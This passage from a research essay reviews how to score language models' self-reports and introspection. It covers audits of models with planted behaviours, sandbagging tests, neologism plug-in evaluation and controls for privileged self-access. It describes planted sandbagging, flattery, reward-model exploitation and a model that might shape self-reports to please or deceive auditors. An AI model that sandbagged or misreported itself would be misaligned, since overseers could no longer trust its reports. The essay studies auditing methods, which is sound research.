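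#### Ten guesses

In AuditBench, an audit succeeds if any of ten predictions is right. If each prediction independently had a 10 per cent chance of being right by luck, at least one would be right 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The benchmark's design makes guessing a bigger concern. It has 14 behaviours, each planted in four of the 56 models. Submitting the same ten behaviours for every model would succeed on 40 models, or 71 per cent, without examining any of them. An investigator with an introspection adapter succeeds on 59 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues do not give the investigator the list of behaviours, so it cannot guess this well, but flattery and self-promotion are among the first things any auditor would suspect.

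Researchers could measure the effect of luck by scoring the ten predictions made about one model against the behaviours of the other models, as with the shuffled names in *Connecting the Dots*. They could also count only the first prediction. Shenoy and colleagues describe the ten predictions as ranked, but the score ignores the ranking.

The investigator's own deductions also inflate the score. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits using only ordinary conversation, so the adapter should be credited only with the improvement over that rate.

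#### Models with nothing to report

A method that always produces a confession isn't penalized if every model in the test has a secret. Shenoy and colleagues checked for false confessions when they tested for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. Their adapter's reports did not cleanly match what two sandbagging models did, so the researchers counted any claim of sandbagging. Such claims made up 33.0 per cent of the responses from those two models and 15.8 per cent of the responses from similar models that did not sandbag.

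The adapter evidently detected something, but an auditor would learn little from one report. If one model in ten sandbagged, a single claim of sandbagging would be true only 19 per cent of the time:

0.1 × 0.330 / (0.1 × 0.330 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 0.19.

A test without controls would show only the 33 per cent. The controls should include models for which the correct report is "nothing unusual", and the judge must accept that answer when it is right.

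### Running the report as a rule

A report that states a rule needs no judge, because a researcher can apply it to new cases and count the correct answers. For a report r, a true rule f and n test inputs, the accuracy is

A(r) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[r(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. "Drop the fraction" scores 132/198, or 67 per cent.

In *Connecting the Dots*, the models could answer in Python, which doesn't need interpreting. The code "x // 3" rounds down and is always right, while "int(x / 3)" drops the fraction and is wrong for some negative numbers. An English report has to be translated into code first, and the translator may have to choose between meanings. "Integer division by 3" means rounding down in Python but dropping the fraction in C, so the same words could score 198 or 132 depending on the translation.

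f can be either the original rule or the function the model actually learned. If the trained model itself answers −3 for −10, then "drop the fraction" is a faithful report of a badly learned function. A study should score the report against both, because comparing it with the model's own outputs measures faithfulness, and comparing it with the original rule shows whether a person would learn the pattern in the data from it.

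A copied list of inputs and outputs scores perfectly on the inputs it contains, so the test needs unseen ones. In *Connecting the Dots*, few if any unseen inputs remain within the training range, and the copied list has no answers outside it. But a researcher who extended the range only upwards would miss the error in "drop the fraction", which is right for all inputs from 99 to 296 because they are positive. It is right for only a third of the inputs from −297 to −100.

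Someone has to decide what "roughly a third" means before the vague report can be executed. If it means the nearest whole number, the report fails on the 66 of 198 inputs that leave a remainder of 2, so it gets the same score as "drop the fraction". If the researcher accepted answers that were off by one, both reports would score 100 per cent. The scores don't reflect a useful difference between the reports, since the errors of "drop the fraction" all involve negative numbers and a short correction would remove them.

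The report "Always returns a whole number" does not help predict which output a given input produces. Each output occurs for three inputs, so someone with only this report could guess the same number every time and be right 3 times in 198.

Habits of behaviour can sometimes be tested in the same way. If a model reports that it switches to French after a certain marker, a researcher can send it prompts with and without the marker and run a language-detection program on the replies, as Kutsyk and Zieliński did. No comparable program exists for flattery, so an LLM judge would have to rate the replies. That is still better than having it rate the report, because the judge can rate each reply without being given the report.

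A model can score highly by denying a rare habit. If it adds invented times of day to 5 per cent of its replies, the report "I never do this" correctly describes the other 95 per cent. To correct for this, a researcher can calculate accuracy separately for replies with and without the behaviour and average the two figures, which gives the denial a score of 50 per cent.

### Measuring what a reader gains

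A rule can be perfectly accurate and still be no use to a person, for instance if it fills 500 lines of code. Another approach is to give the report to a reader, ask the reader to predict the model's outputs, and measure the gain:

G = A(reader with the report) − A(reader without it).

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs this kind of test in two phases, with both human and LLM readers, and nobody has to decide whether the explanation sounds right. The useless report about whole numbers would score close to zero. "Roughly a third" would score high, as it should, because a reader who knew nothing about the function could now predict most of its outputs.

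The gain also depends on how predictable the model already is. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training that changes a model's behaviour to fit the rules it states. A predictor that had not seen the rule was right 73.0 per cent of the time before this training, 78.5 per cent after it, and 81.5 per cent after another version of it. If a reader with the rule were right 85 per cent of the time in every case, the gain would fall from 12 points to 6.5 and then 3.5, even though the rule was just as helpful. Dividing each gain by the largest gain possible makes the fall less steep, from 44 to 30 to 19 per cent, but does not remove it. *Self-CTRL* suggests that vague rules contribute to this problem. Fitting a model's behaviour to a vague rule makes it act more like any well-behaved model, which a reader can predict without the rule.

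An explanation can also give away the answer. In *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023) gave small language models human-written explanations for common-sense questions. On one dataset, training and testing with explanations raised accuracy from 57.2 to 98.9 per cent. Those explanations summarised why each option was right or wrong, so the models probably had little left to work out.

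*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways of testing a reader. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the output for the input being explained. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees one input with its output and explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input. An explanation that only repeats the answer helps much less with the altered input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) bases its normalized measure of gain on counterfactual tests and finds that explanations improved predictions for every model it evaluated.

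LLM readers are cheap, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can predict the answer without using the explanation. Occasionally giving the reader a false report would test for this. If its predictions stay the same, it isn't using the reports, so its accuracy isn't evidence of their quality.

### Beating a reader who has the data

Michie's ultra-strong criterion replaces the uninformed reader with one who has studied the training data:

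G* = A(reader with the report) − A(reader with the data).

A report that copies the data does not improve a reader's score on this test, and the report "Drop the fraction" lowers it. Anyone who studies the 198 examples will notice that −10 gives −4 and can work out the right rule, so a reader given the report would score 33 points lower than one without it. Even a perfect report could not raise the score, because the pattern is too easy to find from the examples. The test is informative only for patterns that people struggle to find but can apply once they are told.

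*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits Muggleton and colleagues with the first experimental demonstration that a machine could meet the criterion, in trials published in 2018. Instead of a language model, they used Metagol, a system that learned logical rules from examples and printed them as a short program.

The researchers disguised the relation "grandparent" as a fact about invented chemicals by giving meaningless names to the people and relationships in a family tree. They recruited 43 cognitive science students with a good background in logic and Prolog, the programming language the rules were written in. One group of 22 studied the examples and tried to find the rule. They then answered seven questions about new cases, saw Metagol's rules, and answered seven more. The other 21 did an unrelated task first and then went straight to the rules.

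Only one student in the first group found the correct rule. That student also got full marks on both tests, and the researchers excluded them from the comparison. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7 after studying the examples and 5.24 after seeing the rules. The group that saw the rules immediately averaged 4.33.

The large gain of 3.48 answers probably overstates the effect of the rules, because the students took the tests in a fixed order and had practice by the second one. Comparing the two groups avoids this and gives a gain of 2.57. The starting score is also suspiciously low. Five of the seven questions asked only whether a relation held, so random guessing would average 2.5 correct answers on those alone. Perhaps many students answered "don't know", which the questionnaire in an earlier trial allowed. Readers of the rules still did clearly better than random guessing.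 Including the successful student who was excluded would only reduce the gain from 3.48 to about 3.32.

The earlier trial tested how well 78 participants understood such rules in general, using four family relations, including "grandfather" and "ancestor". Participants who could give a rule its everyday name answered more questions about it correctly, but asking them to think of a name beforehand did not help. Finding the name may be a sign of understanding rather than a cause of it. A model that replied "grandparent" would save the reader from having to find the name, and language models are much better suited to doing this than Metagol was.

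*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a later study, shows why a judge's approval can't replace such a trial. Language models turned learned programs into explanations meant to teach people an active learning strategy. These explanations received higher ratings than ones from fixed templates or from simply prompting a language model, but people who read them did no better than people who learned by themselves.

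#### A novice and a length limit

Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BoxingGym*, ran a similar test with language models in place of people. A "scientist" model performs ten experiments in a simulated environment, such as measuring a falcon population in different years. It then writes an explanation for a "novice" model, GPT-4o, which must make predictions without doing any experiments. The explanation's length is limited because a good explanation should be short as well as predictive.

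The researchers measured prediction error relative to always guessing the average, so zero means the predictions were no better than that guess, and a negative number means they were better. The table gives some results with GPT-4o as both scientist and novice, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Scientist before experiments | Scientist after ten experiments | Novice with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
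| Falcon population | 1.95 | −0.57 | −0.65 |
| Predators and prey | 0.38 | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| Survival after mastectomy | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Judgments of moral dilemmas | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.68 |

Because the scientist and the novice are the same model, the first column of results shows roughly how well a reader would predict without a report. Compared with that, the explanations improved predictions on the falcon and predator-prey tasks but worsened them on the other two. The second column shows roughly how well a reader would predict after studying the data, which is the comparison Michie wanted. Only the falcon explanation led to better predictions than that, and by less than the margin of error.

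In the mastectomy result, the scientist's own predictions became worse with more data, so its explanation may have accurately conveyed a bad theory. A low score for the novice can mean either that the scientist learned little or that it explained badly, and the researcher can only tell which by also looking at the scientist's predictions.

GPT-4o is an old model, and Gandhi and colleagues found that larger models generally wrote more useful explanations. The scientist also had its results in the prompt, whereas a self-report of learned knowledge has to come from the weights. The same test would work for such self-reports, with a fine-tuned model as the scientist.

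The length limit has to be well below the length of the data. Ten measurements fit in a few lines, so a scientist could pass them all on without explaining anything.

### Replacing a learned word with its description

Researchers can also test a report by how it affects a model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught the open model Gemma 3 4B invented words. They trained only the new word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the model. For one word, each training example was a request ending in "Give me a [new word] answer", followed by a single-sentence reply. After about 2,100 examples, the word alone made Gemma answer in one sentence.

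The researchers then asked Gemma what the word meant. To test the reply, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the gap closed between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples:

score = (x − normal) / (training examples − normal).

In the first test of this method, Gemma gave "lack" as one of its synonyms for the single-sentence word. Gemma's answers averaged 42.9 sentences normally and 15.8 when it was asked for a "lack answer", while answers in the training examples averaged 1.2. Asking for a "lack answer" therefore closed 65 per cent of the gap, calculated as (15.8 − 42.9)/(1.2 − 42.9).

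For longer descriptions, Gemma answered a questionnaire about each word, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into an instruction.

| Trained behaviour | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
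| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The averages make the long descriptions look closer to the words than they are, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. A good description should have the same effect as the word, so overshooting is also an error. The description for wrong answers overshot the word by 24 points, and the one for "like" fell short by 71. Ignoring direction, the descriptions were off by about 18 points on average, twice the 9-point gap between the averages of 92 and 83. The description for long answers was almost a perfect match, at 39 per cent against the word's 36.

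The test is good at exposing self-reports that sound plausible but are wrong. The word for frequent use of "like" started with the same embedding as the ordinary word "single", and the top synonyms Gemma gave for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" itself. These probably reflect the starting embedding rather than what training changed. When used in the prompt, the synonyms closed at most 5 per cent of the gap.

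However, a matching score does not guarantee matching behaviour. The description of the word for wrong answers told Gemma to reply with a random word or string of characters, or to add misspellings, which certainly produces bad answers but hardly the same ones as the word itself. Sentences and words can be counted without judgement, but another LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to rate the answers for flattery, refusal and wrongness. For those traits, the scoring still relied on judgement, though of the behaviour rather than the description.

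A true but useless description, such as "answers in English", would change nothing and score about zero. A vague one would get partial credit, as when "unique" scored 17 per cent for flattery. A copy of the training data might score well, because a model can imitate examples in its prompt. When Hewitt and colleagues put ten training examples in the prompt, Gemma did much worse than with the trained word, but the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did quite well. A length limit is therefore more necessary when a stronger model receives the description.

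The test also doesn't show that a person would understand the description. The word "lack" also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4, but few people would guess that a "lack answer" is a short one. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They are evidence of what the new word does to a model, but they don't meet the proposed criterion, which requires words a person can use.

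Researchers could apply plug-in evaluation to fine-tuned models too. They would give the original model the self-report as an instruction and compare its behaviour with that of the fine-tuned model. "I add French phrases if the prompt contains French" should reproduce the habit quite closely, while "I have unusual language habits" should not.

### Choices that remain

These methods score a report by counting correct predictions or measuring a change in behaviour, instead of asking for an opinion of the report. But someone still has to choose the reader, the test cases and the length limit, and each choice can change which report scores highest.

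The same explanation can help one reader and hinder another. On a second dataset, Yao and colleagues found that explanations lowered the accuracy of models trained without any. Models that had learned to use explanations reached 87.8 per cent with them, compared with 69.5 per cent for models that never saw any. The researchers' measure therefore adds the two gains together, which avoids choosing between the two kinds of reader but gives a number that describes neither. Muggleton and colleagues' students could read Prolog, but most hospital doctors cannot. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* concludes that an AI scientist should adapt its teaching to what the recipient already knows, in which case researchers would have to specify the recipient when they report a score.

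The choice of test cases determines which mistakes count. "Drop the fraction" is a perfect description for someone who will only use positive numbers. If one in ten patients in the pneumonia records had asthma, a report of the asthma pattern could improve a reader's overall accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. A longer report on something common and harmless might improve it more. Testing asthmatic patients separately would show the value of the asthma report, but only a researcher who already suspected the pattern would think to do that. For ordinary knowledge, it may be better to choose some of the cases based on the report. If it mentions asthma, for example, the researcher tests patients with and without asthma.

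Length limits stop a model from copying its data, but they can also exclude good reports. Kutsyk and Zieliński asked for a single sentence, which suits a model with one planted habit. The model with 52 habits for exploiting reward models could not have described them all in one sentence, though it could have stated the aim behind them. A researcher could measure the gain at several lengths, say 20, 100 and 500 words. The rule for dividing by 3 would reach its full score at the shortest length, while a copied list would score higher only as it got longer. A report of a pattern with many real exceptions would also score higher with more words, so a slow rise does not prove copying.

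## Testing whether a report draws on the model itself

A high score shows that a model's reports are correct, but not that the model drew on itself to produce them. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices for fictional characters with random preferences. Suppose a model trained to choose washing machines for Gregor Samsa reports that he cares more about noise than price. The wording of the question may have suggested that answer, or it may match what most buyers want or what most AI systems would say. Assigning preferences at random rules out general knowledge as the explanation for a high score, but an outsider could still estimate the preferences from the choices used to train the model.

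Each of these possible sources has its own control.

| Possible source of a correct report | Control |
|---|---|
| The prompt | A classifier that sees only the input |
| Knowledge of how AI systems behave | The average over other models, or the same question about AI in general |
| The model's visible behaviour | A second model trained on examples of that behaviour |
| The training data | An outside reader who has the data |

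A model that beats a control must have used something the control lacked. If the control does just as well, its source was enough to answer that well, but the model may still have reached its answers in another way.

### How large an advantage counts

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the description. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) objects with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and later shows them the thermometer, and the person correctly concludes that they have a fever. The fever caused the report, but the person learned of the fever from a thermometer that anybody in the room could have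 read.

Song and colleagues therefore say that a model introspects only when it learns about its internal states by a method more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The third party has no special knowledge of the situation. They limit the computation because an outsider with enough of it could copy the model and examine its internals. Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, finds this definition more compelling than the lightweight kind. He counted a model as noticing an injected concept only if it reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because once the model had mentioned the concept, anyone could have read it in the text.

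Song and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the system picks words from the model's probabilities. Each model wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. Models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same sentence, and none did better than chance. A model could in principle detect that it had written words to which it assigned low probability, which an outsider without its weights could not do, but these models evidently did not.

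### Answers that the input gives away

Some experiments ask a model to predict labels that researchers computed from the model's activations. Accurate predictions may be evidence that the model can access those activations, unless the input alone is enough to predict the labels. Singh and colleagues tested whether it was.

In one such experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, the prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. The researchers used the activations to measure how strongly the model favoured each answer, and sorted the results into three groups. After seeing 30 labelled examples, the model had to name the group for new cases. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a linear classifier that received only the embeddings of two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them.

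Llama 3 70B named the right group 46 per cent of the time for the true answer and 54 per cent for the false one, while the classifier scored 50 and 55 per cent. Gemma 3 27B scored 48 and 42 per cent, compared with 57 and 50 for the classifier. The classifier probably learned from many more examples than the 30 in the model's prompt, so the models may not be worse at the task. But the task clearly does not require access to anything hidden.

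Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment that removed the clue from the input. In the original version, by Ji-An and colleagues, a probe learned to distinguish short descriptions of ethical and unethical actions from a model's activations, and the model then had to predict the probe's output. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, so its output still depended on the activations but no longer matched any recognisable property of the sentences. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from well above chance to nearly that of always choosing the more common label. In the original version, the model had probably been judging the sentences rather than reading its activations. However, a probe fitted to random labels may pick out a direction that the model never uses, so failure to report it is weak evidence about whether the model can report regularities that do shape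 its outputs.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) hid the target from readers in a different way. Models repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score that a hidden rule computed from their activations. Someone reading the conversation could not tell what the score rewarded. In one test the rule rewarded positive sentiment, and the activations became more positive even when the scores were random. Across four models and three datasets, the real scores had only small and inconsistent effects. But the models were trying to control a state, which is harder than reporting one.

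#### Altered activations and odd prompts

When researchers inject a concept into a model's activations, the prompt contains no clue, so a correct report has to depend on the activations. But the model may only be detecting that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues separated these possibilities with a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept.

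Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B at first reproduced Lindsey's result with Claude, detecting a fair share of injections and rarely reporting one in normal trials. They also reported injections in many gaslight trials. That alone does not show that they can't detect injections, because the only other answer available was that nothing had happened. A fairer test added a third option, manipulation through the text. Llama then performed near chance and chose injection too often, while Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention. Singh and colleagues could not test the version of Claude that Lindsey used. They conclude only that the original design could not establish that models have the ability, not that models lack it.

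*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect that a concept has been injected without being able to identify the concept. This ability would contribute little to the proposed test of interpretability, because an auditor who learns that a model is unusual still has to find out in what way.

### A second model that has studied the first

A language model trained on examples of the target's behaviour is a much stronger control than a linear classifier. Binder and colleagues introduced this control in 2024. They asked models about properties of answers the models had not yet given, and allowed no written reasoning. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should answer "u" when asked for the second character of its completion.

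The researchers trained each model on 30,000 such questions about itself, and trained other models on the same number of questions about that model. They then tested all the models on kinds of tasks not included in the training. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent for Llama predicting GPT-4o. Greater general ability cannot explain the result, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. More training data did not help much either, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000 examples. For GPT-3.5, a weaker model, the advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points.

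Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally simulates its answer and then reads the requested property from it. A different model cannot do this because it lacks the first model's weights. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access, but only to a single short answer. The trained models could not predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, and the training did not consistently improve their results on other tests of self-knowledge. Simulating one answer also does not reveal a general habit, because a habit spans many prompts.

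#### Introspect-Bench

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) looked for the same advantage without fine-tuning. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks. Models predict a particular word in their answer, predict how they would resolve an ethical dilemma if they reasoned step by step, identify which of several similar prompts produced a text, and write clues to help a fresh copy of themselves guess a word.

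Models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). This was an easier test than Binder and colleagues' experiment, because the other models had not been trained to predict the model in question. The word-guessing task also showed little difference between the models, as all of them scored above 90 per cent.

A model could predict its eventual choice in a dilemma by giving its immediate reaction, so Naphade and colleagues recorded that reaction separately. GPT-5.2's predictions matched the choices it made after reasoning more closely than its immediate reactions did. It therefore did more than repeat its first impression, though a prompt to imagine a careful answer might have improved an outsider's predictions too.

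#### Llama predicts Qwen

The clearest negative result comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that looks for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a program with a function that returns random whole numbers. In 26 of 30 answers, it said the function would return values from 2 to 9 for certain inputs, when the true range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this mistake in 1 of 30 answers, so the original names were evidently the cause.

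Each such experiment yields a yes-or-no question about whether an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 questions about Qwen's behaviour, then trained separate copies of both on questions about Llama's. On 1,497 new questions about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama, neither model predicted itself better than the other predicted it. All four trained versions came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and only read the conversation.

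Li had found an advantage for self-explanation with the same two models, in questions about hints. Karvonen and colleagues are not sure why the results differ. Such advantages may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues found none on hints with another pair of models. A wide range of behaviours may instead require more training, because a model has to learn its general tendencies before private information can help. The questions may also have favoured outside models, because each edit tested a hypothesis that an outside model had proposed after reading the conversations. Causes that only the model itself could detect would seldom have been tested.

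#### A large gap with a weak opponent

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite result. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B an additional role, the observer, which shares the assistant's weights and answers questions about the assistant's behaviour. They trained the observer on questions whose answers they could check against the assistant's replies. On five new tests, such as judging whether the assistant had lied or flattered the user, the observer averaged an AUC of 0.907, where 0.5 is guessing. Two larger models, trained on the same data about Qwen, reached 0.684 and 0.647.

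The gap is weaker evidence of privileged access than it looks, because the trained outsiders did much worse than an untrained one. GLM-5.3, an outside model with no training on Qwen, scored 0.828 by reading the transcripts. On a test of whether the assistant had falsely claimed to have run code or to be human, GLM-5.3 scored 0.995, while the trained outsiders scored between 0.52 and 0.63. The training seems to have transferred badly to them, so we can learn little from their low scores about what an outsider can know.

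The observer's lead over GLM-5.3 is a more conservative estimate of its advantage. This lead disappeared when both wrote out their reasoning before answering, scoring 0.823 and 0.822. The researchers suspect that stating a single probability loses information. They also leave open whether the observer introspects or has just learned to model the assistant's behaviour.

### What most AI systems would do

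Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used a control that doesn't require training a second model to learn about the target. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine sets of behavioural tests. In the flattery test, for example, they measured for each academic subject how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. They then asked the model to predict those rates. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, averaged over models and tests.

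| Information supplied | Model about itself | Model about AI agents in general | Average of other models about themselves | Outside analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 | |
| The model's measured behaviour in other situations | 0.19 | | | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 | |

The average measured behaviour of the other models, which requires no question to anybody, had a correlation of 0.53.

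The comparison between 0.24 and 0.35 is slightly unfair, since an average of many predictions contains less random error than one prediction. Blandfort and Pawar also ran a comparison without this problem. If pᵢ is model i's predictions about itself and bⱼ is model j's measured behaviour, the self-advantage is

mean of r(pᵢ, bᵢ) − mean of r(pᵢ, bⱼ) for j ≠ i.

The two means were 0.27 and 0.25, so a model's description of itself fit the other models almost as well as it fit the model itself.

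Such a result is informative only if the models differ. The researchers estimated the share of behaviour specific to one model as 1 − (r_pool/c)², where r_pool is the correlation between its behaviour and the average of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement error allows. The share was about 0.04 for the difficulty of academic subjects, which left almost nothing individual to know, and reached about 0.97 on tests of agents following company policies. Models also forecast poorly on those tests, but they saw only the opening of a long interaction, and anyone would find the rest hard to predict.

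The one clear effect of asking models about themselves, rather than about AI agents in general, was to lower their estimates by 15 percentage points on tests where a high rate is harmful. The study did not detect that the leading models described themselves better than smaller ones, but it was too small to rule out a moderate advantage. Predictions based on the exact questions still added a little information, with a correlation of 0.12, after accounting for the other models' behaviour. This might reflect self-knowledge or a better reading of the questions.

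Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the failure occurs because a rate across many situations exists only in the weights and is never active as a whole. Training can connect a report to the answer to a single prompt because that answer exists in the activations that produce it. But Plunkett and colleagues' models could partly report their characters' preferences before any training in reporting, and those preferences also apply across many choices. Because these preferences were random, an average over other models could not have supplied them. Planted knowledge may be easier to report because fine-tuning makes one concept unusually active. A character acquired in ordinary training may leave nothing as distinct, so *Strangers to Themselves* is the better guide to unplanted habits.

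### A reader with the training data

Binder and colleagues define introspection by comparing a model with a stronger one that has the first model's training data. They did not run that comparison, but assumed that examples of the first model's behaviour would serve about as well as its training data. The full test is impractical for a commercial model because the data is enormous and usually private, but it is easy to run on a fine-tuned model. A researcher gives another model the fine-tuning dataset but no access to the fine-tuned model, then asks both models the same questions.

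The result depends heavily on which reader the model is compared with. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 did better after fine-tuning on thousands of examples than with up to 200 in its prompt, so the fine-tuned model beat a reader of the same kind that had less data. But a short program could locate City 50337 from three distances with very little computation, and a regression on Gregor Samsa's choices should recover his preferences far more accurately than the model reports them. If those readers count as third parties, neither report shows an advantage that would satisfy Song and colleagues.

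The reader and the model can also disagree because the model learned something different from what the data shows. GPT-3.5, for example, came to predict heads more often than its biased coin had landed heads. A careful reader of the data would give the coin's true rate, which does not match the model's predictions. The reader could not have discovered this mismatch from the dataset, because the model's error arose in training.

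### Whether the criterion needs privileged access

On one view, it does not matter whether a report draws on the model itself. A hospital that wants to know what its records have in common needs a true answer in plain words. If another model could have found the asthma pattern by reading the records, the first model's report is no less true or useful. The controls then matter mainly because they show whether a cheaper method would have given the same answer.

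If a report can be based on the data alone, a pass reveals little about the model. It may only mean that the pattern is easy to find and describe. Such a report can also be accurate and still miss what a particular model has learned. In the pneumonia project, the rule-learning program found the asthma pattern, but that didn't make the neural network interpretable, and the program missed the chest-pain pattern that the network had probably learned.

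The opposite view, which follows from Li's definition and from that of Song and colleagues, is that a model passes only if it beats every outsider with equal resources. Few reports of learned knowledge have faced that test, and the evidence from those that have is mixed. This standard protects against reports that merely sound personal, but a better outside reader could turn a pass into a failure without any change in the model or its report. It would also reject some reports that do depend on the model. For example, a patient may judge a fever by feel as well as a doctor does with a thermometer, and the patient's report still depends on the fever.

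The disagreement is easier to settle if we separate two claims. "In these records, patients with asthma died less often" is a claim about data, and anyone can check it in the records regardless of where it came from. "I predict a lower risk for patients with asthma" is a claim about one model. It could be true of one network and false of another trained on the same records, so reading the records cannot settle it. Accepting such a claim because the model reports it requires evidence that the report would have been different if the model had learned something else, but the report does not have to be better than an outsider's.

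Researchers could test this by training n copies of a model on the same data, with different random starting points or for different lengths of time, and asking each copy the same question. Let A(rᵢ, mⱼ) be the accuracy of copy i's report as a description of copy j. Then

T = (1/n) Σᵢ A(rᵢ, mᵢ) − (1/(n(n − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ A(rᵢ, mⱼ)

measures how much better the reports fit the copies that gave them. An outsider who reads only the data has one report for all the copies and scores exactly zero. So does a model that recites what AI systems usually do. The calculation is the same as Blandfort and Pawar's self-advantage, but with copies that share their training data in place of unrelated models.

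Existing experiments have tested parts of this. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 of another model's answers. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent, although they had not trained it to describe the change. Guo and colleagues found the same tendency in explanations of single answers, and SAR's reports of switching to French became common only once the model had acquired the habit. But Blandfort and Pawar found that models fine-tuned on records of their own behaviour partly described how they had behaved before the fine-tuning. One model in *Connecting the Dots* predicted the outputs of the function 1.75x well but gave definitions that did not fit its predictions. The evidence that reports depend on the model itself is better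 for single answers and some planted behaviours than for general habits.

A score near zero would be ambiguous if the copies had all learned the same thing, so the researchers would have to choose data that leaves room for differences, such as noisy coin flips. A positive score could also mislead, because copies with a stronger habit of taking risks might use the word "risk" more often in any answer, without describing themselves. The researchers could detect this by also asking each copy about a different AI system. If that answer changed as much as the copy's answer about itself, the training would have shifted its vocabulary or its general expectations of AI.

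Singh and colleagues would still not call a positive result introspection in the strong sense. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some threshold, and it would be right every time without representing anything about itself. That objection matters for a theory of machine self-knowledge, but a rule that reliably produced true and specific reports would be enough for someone who wants to know what a model has learned.

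## Reporting knowledge that people do not already have

Researchers who plant a pattern in a model can check its self-report against that pattern. A scientist who hopes to learn something new from a model has no such answer to check against, and no correct descriptions to train a reporting adapter on. The scientist can still test a stated rule by running it on new cases or giving it to a reader. But if the model reports nothing useful, it is unclear whether it was unable to put what it learned into words or had learned nothing that a few words could express.

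### Microscope AI

The hope of learning about the world by studying a trained model predates most research on self-report. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a forum post based on long discussions with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, describes one version, called microscope AI. People would train a model to predict some body of data, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves, while the model would take no actions.

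The post illustrates the idea with Google Translate, whose users want the translations it outputs. A microscope would instead give people access to all the knowledge of language the system picked up while learning to translate.

Microscope AI relied on outside tools instead of self-report. With these tools, nobody has to trust what the model writes, which is an advantage because a model that had learned to please or deceive its readers could shape its self-reports to do so. But the tools may produce far more than a person can absorb. Olah compares fully analyzing a network to turning it back into readable code, which might be as long as the core of the Linux operating system. He also thought microscopes probably could not compete with AI systems that act, and he had more hope for other uses of interpretability, such as auditing.

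Olah conjectures that models' concepts become clearer as the models approach roughly human level, and increasingly alien beyond it. If so, a model might have no ordinary words for its most original knowledge. Self-reports already tend to drift towards familiar ideas, as when the models in *Connecting the Dots* identified Ankara as Istanbul.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravitation

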